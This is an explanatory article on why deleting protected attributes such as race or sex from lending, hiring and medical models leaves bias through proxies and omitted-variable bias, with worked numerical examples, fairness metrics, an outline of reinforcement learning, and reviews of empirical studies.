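# Bias that remains after sensitive features are removed, and reinforcement learning as a way to reduce it

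## Protected attributes, proxies and the basic idea of reinforcement learning

A prediction model can treat groups of people unequally even after its designers delete the data on which group each person belongs to, because the remaining data carry some of the same information. Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that measures such differences between groups and tries to reduce them. Some of its methods use reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards.

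A hypothetical lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It trains a model on ten years of past loans, after deleting the column that records each applicant's sex. The model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, even though nobody wrote a rule about women. The remaining data include occupation, weekly hours, gaps in employment and card purchases. Men and women differ on average in several of these, so scores based on them can differ too.

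Features are the facts a model is given about a person. The label is the outcome it has to predict, here 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. During training, a program goes through past cases and adjusts a formula until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The result is usually a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves applicants who score above a chosen threshold. Training uses any feature that improves the match, whether it reflects the ability to repay or mostly reflects sex. The labels can also be biased. If the lender's staff were quicker to record a late payment as a default when the borrower was a woman, the model would learn to reproduce that pattern. This is called label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcomes that disadvantages one group.

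A protected attribute, written S, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not discriminate. The law determines which characteristics are protected. For the United States, the Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* list race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the list varies by statute. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that partly or wholly predicts S. A postcode in a segregated city is an obvious proxy for race, but combinations are harder to spot. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly correlated with being female when the chapter was written. One such signal barely helps to predict sex, but a browsing history contains many that can be combined. A hidden dependency is a link between S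 and other features that nobody has identified or that no single feature shows.

### Why people delete the attribute, and how they learned that it fails

Feature exclusion, the deletion of S before training, takes one line of code and looks neutral, and anyone can check it by reading the feature list. The law often requires it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, bars credit-scoring models from using protected attributes as inputs, according to the Stanford MS&E 125 notes. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) write in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that lending algorithms exclude race and gender to comply with fair lending law, but can still inadvertently favour certain groups.

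The concern that a seemingly neutral variable can stand in for a protected attribute predates machine learning. In redlining, lenders could refuse or limit their services across whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour, without any rule that mentioned race. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied the same problem in rules that software extracts from databases. They showed that removing every sensitive attribute does not guarantee the absence of discrimination if someone can combine the remaining data with outside knowledge.

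*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, extends that paper and works through an example with invented numbers. In the example, 25% of people across New York City are in the bad credit class, compared with 95% of people in one neighbourhood. The dataset has no race column, so it doesn't show whether this is a case of redlining. Census data then shows that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Only five of every 100 residents are outside the bad credit class, so even if all five are black, 75 of the 80 black residents, or about 94%, are in it. Their rate is therefore at least 3.7 times the city's, which can be calculated without knowing any individual's race.

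In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described the general phenomenon as discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. They argued that deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and the sex the user is interested in almost surely does not hide homosexuality, citing an informal study that had predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. They also noted that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect without anyone knowing that it exists, so trying to find and delete the proxies by hand could miss some.

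Dwork and colleagues used the name "fairness through blindness" for the strategy of ignoring protected attributes, which redundant encodings defeat. It is now commonly called fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use this name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and dismiss the approach as ineffective. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define it formally in *Counterfactual Fairness*, where an algorithm is fair under this definition so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes to reach a decision.

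That definition is too weak, and Kusner and colleagues argue that deletion can also introduce unfairness where there was none. Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Suppose too that people of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge them. If the insurer's model also has race as an input, it can subtract the part of the colour preference associated with race, leaving a measure of aggressiveness. In a linear model this works exactly. The example is stylised, since a real insurer does not know why its customers prefer certain cars, but it shows that leaving S out can make a model less fair. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) similarly concludes that algorithms should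 include responsibly collected data on protected attributes, because collecting them may reduce discrimination and even raise profits.

### Measuring the difference between groups

If we cannot tell from the feature list whether a model is fair, we have to look at its decisions. Suppose the hypothetical lender knew whether each applicant would have repaid a loan, including those it turned away. Real lenders cannot know this, which is a separate problem. The counts might look like this.

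| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 70 |
| Would repay, and lender approves | 48 | 42 |
| Would default | 40 | 30 |
| Would default, and lender approves | 12 | 3 |
| All approvals | 60 | 45 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. Here it is 60% minus 45%, or 15 percentage points. The measure is easy to compute because it needs no labels, but this also makes it easy to satisfy with poor decisions. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, and still satisfy the measure as long as the approval rates match.

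The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people deserving the favourable decision who receive it. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 48 of 60 men (80%) and 42 of 70 women (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. Women who would repay are therefore twice as likely to be refused as men who would (40% compared with 20%).

Equalized odds is stricter because it requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the model wrongly accepts. The lender fails both requirements. It approves 30% of the men who would default but only 10% of the women who would, so in effect it holds women to a higher standard. It helps to check which outcome a study calls positive, because many credit models predict default instead of repayment, and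 then false positives and false negatives swap names.

Both error-based measures assume that the label is correct. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily, and a resident without an arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught. Equal true positive rates on such a label would not correct for the unequal policing that produced it.

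A fourth number, the AUC, measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat the lender's yes-or-no decisions as a score with two levels, the AUC is 0.75 among both men and women. The model therefore separates good borrowers from bad ones equally well in both groups, but it refuses good female borrowers twice as often as good male borrowers. A lender that monitored only the AUC would miss this difference.

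Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict when groups differ in how often the label is positive. If 60% of men and 70% of women would repay a loan, a perfect model would approve exactly those people. It would satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity. To equalize the approval rates, the lender would have to refuse some women who would repay or lend to some men who would not.

### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

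The law also distinguishes between inputs and outcomes. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means that a rule which never mentions the attribute still burdens one group more, whether or not anyone intended it. Feature exclusion stops a model from using S explicitly but does not prevent disparate impact. The four-fifths rule, from American employment guidelines, tests for disparate impact by asking whether every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender's ratio is 45 to 60, or 75%, which falls short. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) point out that a designer can produce equal impact through deliberately unequal treatment, so a remedy for disparate impact may look like direct discrimination. In the United States, the place of disparate impact in credit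 regulation is disputed. A federal rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed it from the credit regulations, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and two organisations sued over the change in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

The lender's model learned from labelled examples. For each past loan, the training program had the right answer and could measure how far off the prediction was. Reinforcement learning does not require a right answer. A program, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number in return, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives over time.

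The lender could hand its applications to such an agent one by one for a month, with a fixed budget. The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment, such as the current applicant's features and the money left. The *action* is to approve or refuse. The *reward* is the number the agent receives as a result: the interest on a good loan, the loss on a bad one, or zero for a refusal. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in a given state. An *episode* is one complete run, here the month, after which the budget resets. Because the agent learns to maximise the total reward over the episode and not just the next reward, a good policy may refuse a passable applicant early in the month to keep money for better ones later.

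The agent observes only the outcome of the action it took, so it must sometimes try actions that look worse. In lending, that would mean approving people who seem likely to default, which is one reason to train such an agent on stored data or in a simulation.

Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and derive the policy from the estimates. The best known is Q-learning, where Q(state, action) stands for the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best known actions afterwards. After each step the program corrects the estimate:

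new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the highest Q in the next state is 12, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 10 to 10.28. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally chooses one at random. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates Q instead, and the method is called deep Q-learning.

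Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs probabilities, such as 0.6 for approval and 0.4 for refusal, and the agent draws an action from them. If the total reward that follows is higher than usual for that state, training adjusts the network's parameters to make the action slightly more probable. If the reward is lower, training makes the action slightly less probable. These methods work well for actions on a continuous scale, such as choosing a weight between 0 and 1, where plain Q-learning would have to compare every option. However, the updates are noisy, because a month that goes well by chance makes every action the agent took that month more probable.

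Reinforcement learning is attractive for fairness because the designer writes the reward. Ordinary neural network training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the parameters. A demographic parity gap computed from yes-or-no decisions stays constant as the parameters change, then jumps when an applicant crosses the threshold. A reinforcement-learning agent can still be trained on such a gap because it needs only the value of the reward. The lender could set the reward at the month's profit minus $1,000 for each point of the gap. Training would then favour policies that narrow the gap wherever doing so costs less than $1,000 of profit per point, but it would do nothing about gaps that the reward leaves out.

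Some problems also don't need full reinforcement learning. If each episode is a single decision, and approving one applicant has no effect on the next, the γ term drops out of the formula and Q is the average reward for an action given the applicant's features. If the rewards for both actions can be worked out from the labels, estimating that average is a supervised learning problem.

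## How a model recovers information that was removed

Suppose two equally qualified groups of loan applicants, A and B, have 1,000 people each. In the past, a lender approved 70% of A and 40% of B. The lender now deletes the group label, S, and trains a model to predict its old decisions. The only remaining feature is whether an applicant holds a shop's loyalty card, as 80% of A and 20% of B do. Within each group, the lender approved applicants with and without the card at the same rate. The card therefore helps predict the decisions only because it indicates which group an applicant probably belongs to.

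### The arithmetic of a proxy

The most accurate score for an applicant is the past approval rate among people with the same features. There are 1,000 cardholders, 800 from A and 200 from B. The lender approved 70% of the 800 (560 people) and 40% of the 200 (80 people), 640 in total, so the model gives every cardholder a score of 0.64. Of the 1,000 people without a card, 200 belong to A and 800 to B. The lender approved 140 from A and 320 from B, so their score is 0.46. Having a card now raises an applicant's score by 18 percentage points, although it made no difference to approval within either group.

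In group A, 80% of people score 0.64 and 20% score 0.46, for an average of 0.604. In group B the shares are reversed and the average is 0.496. The gap between the averages is 0.108, or 36% of the old gap of 0.30. That 36% is 0.6 squared, because the difference in card ownership (80% minus 20%) is multiplied in twice. The model gives the card a weight of 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the difference in ownership then produces a gap of 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108 between the group averages.

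A second card of the same kind makes the group easier to guess. Suppose 80% of A and 20% of B hold the second card, and that within each group, people who hold one card are no more or less likely to hold the other.

| Cards held | Members of A | Members of B | Share belonging to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 640 | 40 | 94.1% | 0.682 |
| One | 320 | 320 | 50.0% | 0.550 |
| None | 40 | 640 | 5.9% | 0.418 |

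The average scores are now 0.629 and 0.471, so about 53% of the old gap remains. With five such cards, 81% would remain. In general, if the features are unrelated to the outcome within each group, the remaining share equals the share of the variance in S that the features explain. This happens as long as the model predicts the old decisions well, even if nobody designed it to guess anyone's group.

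The lender still has to turn scores into decisions. With one card and a cut-off of 0.5, it approves every cardholder and nobody else, or 80% of A and 20% of B. The gap is now 60 points, double what it was before the lender had a model. The old process approved 64% of cardholders, and the cut-off raises that to 100%. *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives an extreme example from hiring, where 49% of women and 51% of men would have a positive outcome and the company knows nothing else about them. A cut-off of 0.5 then rejects every woman and accepts every man.

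If the lender instead lowered its cut-off to 0.45, it would approve everyone and the gap would disappear. An auditor who looked only at average scores would miss both changes.

Deleting S still helped here. A model that kept S would score everyone in A at 0.70 and everyone in B at 0.40, so a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all of A and none of B.

### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call the mechanism omitted-variable bias, and Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, sets it out for linear regression. Suppose that past outcomes followed the rule

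y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e

where y is the outcome, x is a legitimate feature, s is the protected attribute coded as 0 or 1, and e is random noise. The coefficient β is the difference that the attribute made to people with the same x. If an analyst leaves s out and fits a line to x alone, the estimated coefficient on x is no longer b₁ but

b₁ + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

Cov(x, s), the covariance, measures how much x and s rise and fall together, and Var(x), the variance, measures how much x varies. In the example with one loyalty card, b₁ is 0, β is 0.30, the covariance is 0.15 and the variance is 0.25. The formula gives 0.30 × (0.15 / 0.25) = 0.18, which is the difference between 0.64 and 0.46.

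In Žliobaitė's example, an invented society pays people 1,000 a month, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 if they are immigrants. A regression fitted to data on ten people, with the ethnicity column removed, predicts pay of 602 plus 128 for each year of education. The immigrants in the data average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6, so the higher reward for education works against immigrants. The model's average prediction is 333 higher for natives than for immigrants. Education at its true value of 100 a year accounts for 260 of that. The other 73 is the part of the immigrant penalty that the regression absorbed into the education coefficient.

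The extra term stays the same however large the sample is. It disappears only if β is zero, meaning the attribute made no difference to people with the same features, or if the covariance is zero, meaning the feature has no linear relation to the attribute.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this idea to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which warned that a variable in a model may act partly or wholly as a statistical proxy for excluded variables such as race or income. The formula suggests that an analyst can detect a proxy by putting S back in and checking whether the feature's coefficient changes. In the loyalty-card example, the coefficient on the card would fall from 0.18 to 0. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule in 2023 that treats such a change as evidence that the variable may contribute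 to unfair discrimination.

### A limit that holds for every model

The formula covers linear regression, while lenders increasingly use more flexible models. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to all of them. Mutual information, written I(S; X), is the average amount of uncertainty about S that disappears once someone knows the features X. If a model computes its prediction Ŷ from X and nothing else about the person, then

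I(S; Ŷ) ≤ I(S; X)

So predictions cannot carry more information about the group than the features do. With two groups of equal size, S holds 1 bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. One loyalty card carries 0.28 bits of it, and two cards carry 0.46. The demographic parity gap for yes-or-no decisions has a similar limit. It cannot exceed the largest difference between the groups in the share of people who fall into any one set of feature values. With one card, that difference is 60 percentage points, and the cut-off of 0.5 produced a gap of exactly that size.

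These are upper bounds, and a model may stay well below them. The lender that approves everyone makes decisions that carry no information about S. But deleting S doesn't change I(S; X), so the upper bound depends entirely on the remaining data.

Ordinary mortgage data can predict protected attributes well. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) used records of Boston mortgage applications with more than 40 variables to predict two protected attributes from the other variables. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound, because lenders that use nontraditional data have more information. The figures measure how well a model could recover these attributes, but a model that predicts default may not use all of that information.

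In a second exercise in the same article, Gillis trained one model to predict default without race, and another without race or the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants was smaller in the second model but did not disappear. It narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables makes predictions that vary less from person to person. The defaults were simulated, so we can infer little about real borrowers from the size of the gap. Still, deleting the obvious proxies one by one looks like a weak remedy, especially when only a combination of features reveals S.

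### Three causes that call for different remedies

The harm in the loyalty-card example required both a proxy and label bias. The two groups were equally qualified, so the 30-point gap in past approvals was an error in the labels, and the model reproduced part of that error in the new scores by using the card. If the labels had been fair, with 55% approved in both groups, the model would have scored everyone at 0.55 regardless of the card. It would also have scored everyone at 0.55 without the card, because it could not have told the groups apart. Researchers have also measured how proxies and label bias interact in messier data.

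The arithmetic would be the same if 70% and 40% were the true repayment rates. The remaining gap would then reflect a real difference between the groups, perhaps caused by discrimination elsewhere, such as in wages. The lender can't distinguish this case from biased labels using its data alone. It would need to know how the labels were produced, which is what Obermeyer and colleagues investigated for a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were.

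Bias can also remain when the labels are fair, because a feature can mean different things in different groups, as car colour did in the insurance example from Kusner and colleagues. In Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, simulated students receive fair college grades, but an alumni interviewer overrates applicants from richer families. A model that has household income as an input learns to adjust those ratings downward. If someone removes income to be fair to poorer students, the model can no longer make that adjustment.

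Suppose now that the labels are correct, that half of each group would repay a loan, and that the only feature is whether an applicant has five years of unbroken employment. People in B more often have career gaps for reasons unrelated to credit, such as caring for children, so fewer of them have five unbroken years, whether or not they would repay.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, unbroken employment | 400 | 250 |
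| Would repay, gaps | 100 | 250 |
| Would default, unbroken employment | 200 | 50 |
| Would default, gaps | 300 | 450 |

A model with S can score employment history separately for each group. An applicant with unbroken employment scores 0.67 in A (400 of 600) and 0.83 in B (250 of 300), while an applicant with gaps scores 0.25 in A and 0.36 in B. Both groups average 0.50, which matches their repayment rates. Without S, the model has to pool the groups, so unbroken employment scores 0.72 and gaps score 0.32. This raises every score in A and lowers every score in B, and the averages become 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. Removing S has created a 12-point gap between two groups that repay equally often, even though the labels are unbiased.

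### When deletion makes outcomes worse

In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan built a simulation of this kind for the Gradient Institute. A company trains a logistic regression (a simple model that outputs a probability) on past hiring decisions to screen job applicants, using experience and gender as inputs. Women make up about 34% of the applicants and have less experience on average than equally suitable men.

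When the model had gender as an input, 27% of the people it selected were women. After Reid and O'Callaghan deleted gender and retrained the model, that share fell to 17%. Women's selection rate dropped from about 72% of the men's rate to about 40%. The model also identified a smaller share of the women the company had hired, and its overall accuracy fell from 77% to 74%.

This happened because the original model had a negative weight on being male, which offset the extra experience that men tended to have. Once gender was removed, nothing offset that experience, so the model ranked suitable women alongside less suitable men. Removing gender also did not hide it well, since experience alone predicted it with 66% accuracy, after weighting for the unequal numbers of men and women.

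Reid and O'Callaghan used synthetic data and chose the relationship that produced the result, so the simulation cannot show how often this happens. They acknowledge that deletion sometimes helps. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Only about 20% of past applicants got the job, so if the figures are plain percentages, a program that rejected everyone would have scored about 80%.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) describes the same pattern in college grades, which may predict job performance differently for people who are the first in their family to graduate. Gillis simulates borrowers whose ability is equal across races, but discrimination in admissions keeps some minority applicants out of college. A model that uses only college attendance overestimates their risk of default, and adding race brings the two groups' predictions closer together. The problem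 is worse when most of the training data comes from white borrowers, because a blind model will then mostly weight each feature as it applies to them.

Removing race and ethnicity from a medical model can harm patients in several groups. *Designing equitable algorithms* considers models that estimate a patient's risk of diabetes to decide who should be screened. Without race and ethnicity in the model, some Asian, Black and Hispanic patients would be advised against a test expected to benefit them, and some white patients would be sent for screening when the expected costs outweigh the benefits.

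Deleting a feature can harm a model even when the feature adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for linear regression, and the Stanford AI Lab explains the work on its blog. They study models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Their smallest example has three legitimate features, each with a true weight of 2, and a fourth feature s that is an exact combination of them (the first, plus twice the second, minus twice the third). The only training example has values of 1, 0 and 0 on the legitimate features, so it contains no evidence about the second or third.

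Without s, the model assigns weights of 2, 0 and 0. With s, it can fit the example using smaller weights overall if it puts weight on both s and the first feature. Because s also depends on the other two features, the model's effective weights become 2, 2 and −2. The second weight is now correct, but the third is further off than before. Deleting s therefore makes predictions worse for people who differ mainly on the second feature and better for people who differ mainly on the third, and it is impossible to tell from the training data which will happen.

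Khani and Liang found the same unevenness in a neural network trained on photographs of celebrities. The network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, using the photograph and a separate input for whether they wore earrings. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy only from 82% to 81%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both or neither, and rose substantially for people who wore just one. This second group did not fit the usual pattern, and the network had been doing badly on them, with 33% accuracy for those who wore only earrings. The experiment therefore partly supports deletion. But in their theory, removing one irrelevant feature makes a model more sensitive to the others, which is a risk for anyone who deletes features one at a time.

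### The argument for keeping the attribute

If a blind model makes inaccurate predictions about people, the obvious alternative is to let it use S. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue for this by separating prediction from decision. A college that cares about fairness should still want the most accurate prediction of how each applicant will perform, and S can only help with that. The college can then address fairness when it uses the predictions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Blinding the model has no added benefit for fairness, and it can misrank applicants even within one group, because omitted-variable bias distorts the weights on the other features.

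Kleinberg and colleagues tested the argument on admissions, using nationally representative data on students from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988. According to Inside Higher Ed, the algorithms aimed to admit as many students as possible who would earn high college grades. Kleinberg and colleagues report that including race as an input can improve both equity and efficiency.

The argument depends on the label. In the loyalty-card example, including S would make the predictions of past approvals more accurate but the scores more unfair, with equally qualified people in the two groups scoring 0.70 and 0.40. The lender could correct this with a lower threshold for B, but only if it knew that the old decisions were biased and by roughly how much. Gillis likewise considers including the attribute unlikely to narrow the gap when it is directly related to the outcome. Gillis uses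 the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling an algorithm's inputs can make it non-discriminatory. Including the attribute doesn't guarantee this any more than excluding it does, so Gillis would have regulators test the outcomes.

One compromise uses S in training but not in decisions. Žliobaitė recommends fitting the regression with S, so that the other coefficients are estimated correctly, and then replacing the S term with a constant that is the same for everyone. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method with the same aim, which can eliminate proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than a ban on the contentious variables. It illustrates the method with data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers.

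The compromise works perfectly for the loyalty card. The regression assigns 0.30 to the group and nothing to the card, and after averaging over the groups everyone scores 0.55. The compromise fails for unbroken employment, because averaging the two groups' scores gives 0.75 for people with unbroken employment and 0.30 for people with gaps. The groups then differ by 13 points, slightly more than with plain deletion. When a feature means different things in different groups, a model can correct for it only if its inputs identify each applicant's group.

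Keeping S means using the attribute directly, so two applicants with identical employment records would get different scores, 0.67 and 0.83, purely because of their group. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) objects that this removes the hidden discrimination but introduces explicit discrimination, which is worse. Defenders can answer that five unbroken years of employment are stronger evidence about someone in B. That is true on average, but an applicant from A who is denied a loan for this reason has done nothing different from the applicant from B.

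The disagreement is partly about what discrimination is. Xiang (2022) contrasts anti-classification, the view that decision-makers should not sort people by protected attributes at all, with anti-subordination, the view that they should not further disadvantage groups that already have less. Deletion satisfies anti-classification almost by definition. *Race-Aware Algorithms* raises the practical objection that discarding demographic data makes bias harder to detect. Even so, Gillis considers it questionable whether a lender could legally include a protected attribute to reduce disparities.

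### When exclusion does work

Deletion works fully when the remaining features carry no information about S. Predictions then carry none either, so approval rates must match across groups. Rich data about people rarely meet this condition, but a short, carefully chosen list of features can roughly meet it. Partial success is more common. With one loyalty card, deletion removed 64% of the gap in average scores, compared with a model trained on biased labels with S as an input.

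*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports that removing protected attributes even outperformed explicit fairness interventions. However, the data were synthetic, and the paper suggests that its proxies may have been weaker than those in real lending.

Omitted-variable bias also disappears when S makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same features (β = 0), even if those features are strongly correlated with S. Scores will still differ between groups if the features do, but using a feature as a stand-in for S won't improve the model's predictions. Better data can bring a lender closer to this condition. If race predicts default only because it is associated with wealth, a lender that measures wealth directly has less use for race or its proxies. Gillis notes that when the attribute matters in its own right, as age may through future income, more data instead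 makes the attribute easier to reconstruct.

A designer could go further and remove every trace of S, including what only combinations of features reveal. But *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that, when the groups differ in how often the label is positive, removing all demographic information is incompatible with equalized odds for yes-or-no outcomes, except in degenerate cases such as predictions that are useless in both groups. Under the same condition, it also conflicts with calibration by group, which requires that a score of 0.6 mean a 60% chance in every group. If scores carry no trace of S, both groups have the same average score, which cannot match two different repayment rates. A lender whose groups repay at 70% and 50% would have to underestimate the first group, overestimate the second, or do both.

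## What happened when real systems left out race, sex or age

Training the same model twice on the same data, once with the protected attribute and once without it, is the most direct way to see what deletion does. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, did this with the Adult dataset, which holds 1994 US census records on about 48,000 people. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers often use the dataset in place of real credit records, which are hard to get, though no bank lends on these predictions.

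In this data, the share of women earning over $50,000 is 36% of the share of men who do, while the four-fifths rule sets a minimum of 80%. Besse and colleagues trained several kinds of model, from logistic regression to gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. With gender among the inputs, the ratio fell below 36% in every model's predictions, so the gap between men and women was wider in the predictions than in the actual incomes. The models also wrongly predicted lower incomes for a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

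Besse and colleagues then deleted gender and retrained three of the models. Neither the ratio nor the accuracy changed much. Training on equal numbers of men and women, with gender still included, did not help either. French courts accept as proof of discrimination a test in which an investigator compares two applicants who differ only in gender. To ensure that a model would pass a version of this test, they gave each person the better of two predictions, one for a man and one for a woman with the same record. The gap between men and women barely changed.

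Besse and colleagues conclude that the models had probably reconstructed gender from correlated columns, though they did not trace which ones. Another explanation also fits the results. Occupation, weekly hours and marital status may predict income so well that gender adds nothing once a model has them, in which case reconstructing it would not have improved the predictions. The labels are recorded incomes rather than an official's judgement of what people deserved, and the women in the data did earn less. Deleting gender failed to narrow the gap under either explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models predicted lower incomes for women because of their gender.

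### Mortgages

Gaps in lending decisions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) show that Black and Hispanic applicants for US mortgages are much more likely to be refused than white and Asian applicants, and Black and Hispanic borrowers also default more often. A higher refusal rate could therefore reflect risk, discrimination or both. American lenders can't legally put race in a credit model, so researchers have to build their own models to compare results with and without it.

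In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied who gains when a mortgage lender replaces logistic regression with machine learning and neither model uses race. Their VoxEU summary is based on a 2018 draft, which used about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. A random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) gave about 65% of white and Asian borrowers a lower risk estimate than logistic regression did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

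The random forest might have combined income, credit score and loan size in ways that identify race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it might have found combinations that predict default for reasons unconnected to race but are more common in some groups. To tell these explanations apart, they started with logistic regression, added race, and then switched to a random forest that also had race. If the forest's gain in accuracy had come mainly from triangulation, adding race to the logistic regression should have produced most of the total gain, but it produced less than 10%. They concluded that the extra flexibility of machine learning was the main cause of the unequal effects, and that triangulation mattered little.

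This is some of the best evidence that proxies don't explain every gap. When Fuster and colleagues simulated lenders' decisions, machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but its unequal risk estimates led to unequal interest rates.

The decomposition is limited because it measures accuracy, and a protected attribute can matter a lot for one group while adding almost nothing to overall accuracy. More recent evidence from personal loans shows this.

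### Personal loans

Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. The platform's model excluded race and gender, and no human took part in approvals or pricing. Lenders are not allowed to record these attributes for such loans, so the audit used estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, and of gender based on first names.

If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans should earn about the same return in every group. In this study, loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So women seem to have paid too much for the risk they posed, and Black borrowers too little.

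Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations. A cautious lender may want higher returns on riskier loans. But the platform lost more of its money on loans to men and Black borrowers, so that policy should have made those loans more profitable. Men and Black borrowers might also be better at turning down bad offers, but the gaps remained in a simulation where everyone accepted the loan they first asked for.

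That left the risk model, whose scores the platform would not share. It did share all the features behind them, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model without race or gender. Their model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. A rebuilt model may differ from the original, so they also compared default rates among borrowers paying the same interest rate. Women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white borrowers, as we would expect if the platform's model made the same errors.

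Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error, but it would have cut approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. So the small accuracy gain that Fuster and colleagues measured does not show how much of the racial gap in their mortgage data came from triangulation.

The audit also found that leaving out a sensitive feature does not always harm the disadvantaged group. Leaving out gender worked against women, but leaving out race gave Black borrowers cheaper loans than their repayment records alone would justify. Putting race back would have raised their average interest rate by about 0.8 points. Whether that would be fairer depends on whether fairness means charging equally risky people the same price or sparing a historically excluded group from higher prices.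 The audit covers only the price of loans that the platform made, so it cannot show whether the platform discriminated against people it refused.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues found a larger effect on women in a simulation for *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022). They trained models under different countries' rules on gender, using public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, a global fintech lender. Ovchinnikov writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that barring the models from using gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. In one simulation, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting lenders use gender would have cut women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% without changing men's.

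Ovchinnikov's explanation resembles the one Reid and O'Callaghan gave for hiring: women have less work experience than men who are equally good borrowers, and a model without gender cannot adjust for that. In Ovchinnikov's simplified example, women also make up only a fifth of past borrowers, so the model mostly learns the pattern for men. The study itself found that omitted-variable bias explained the harm in the traditional statistical models. In the machine-learning models, the harm came from training, because removing gender changed which features the procedure built and kept. Some features are useful only in combination with gender.

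The figure of 2.8 refers to the gap between men and women in positive predictive value, which here means the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has probably been stricter with women, but not necessarily. Coots and colleagues explain why in their discussion of default rates. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves anyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If one group has more people far below 10%, its approved members will repay more often even though the lender applied the same standard to all. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gap is, since 2.8 times half a percentage point is still small.

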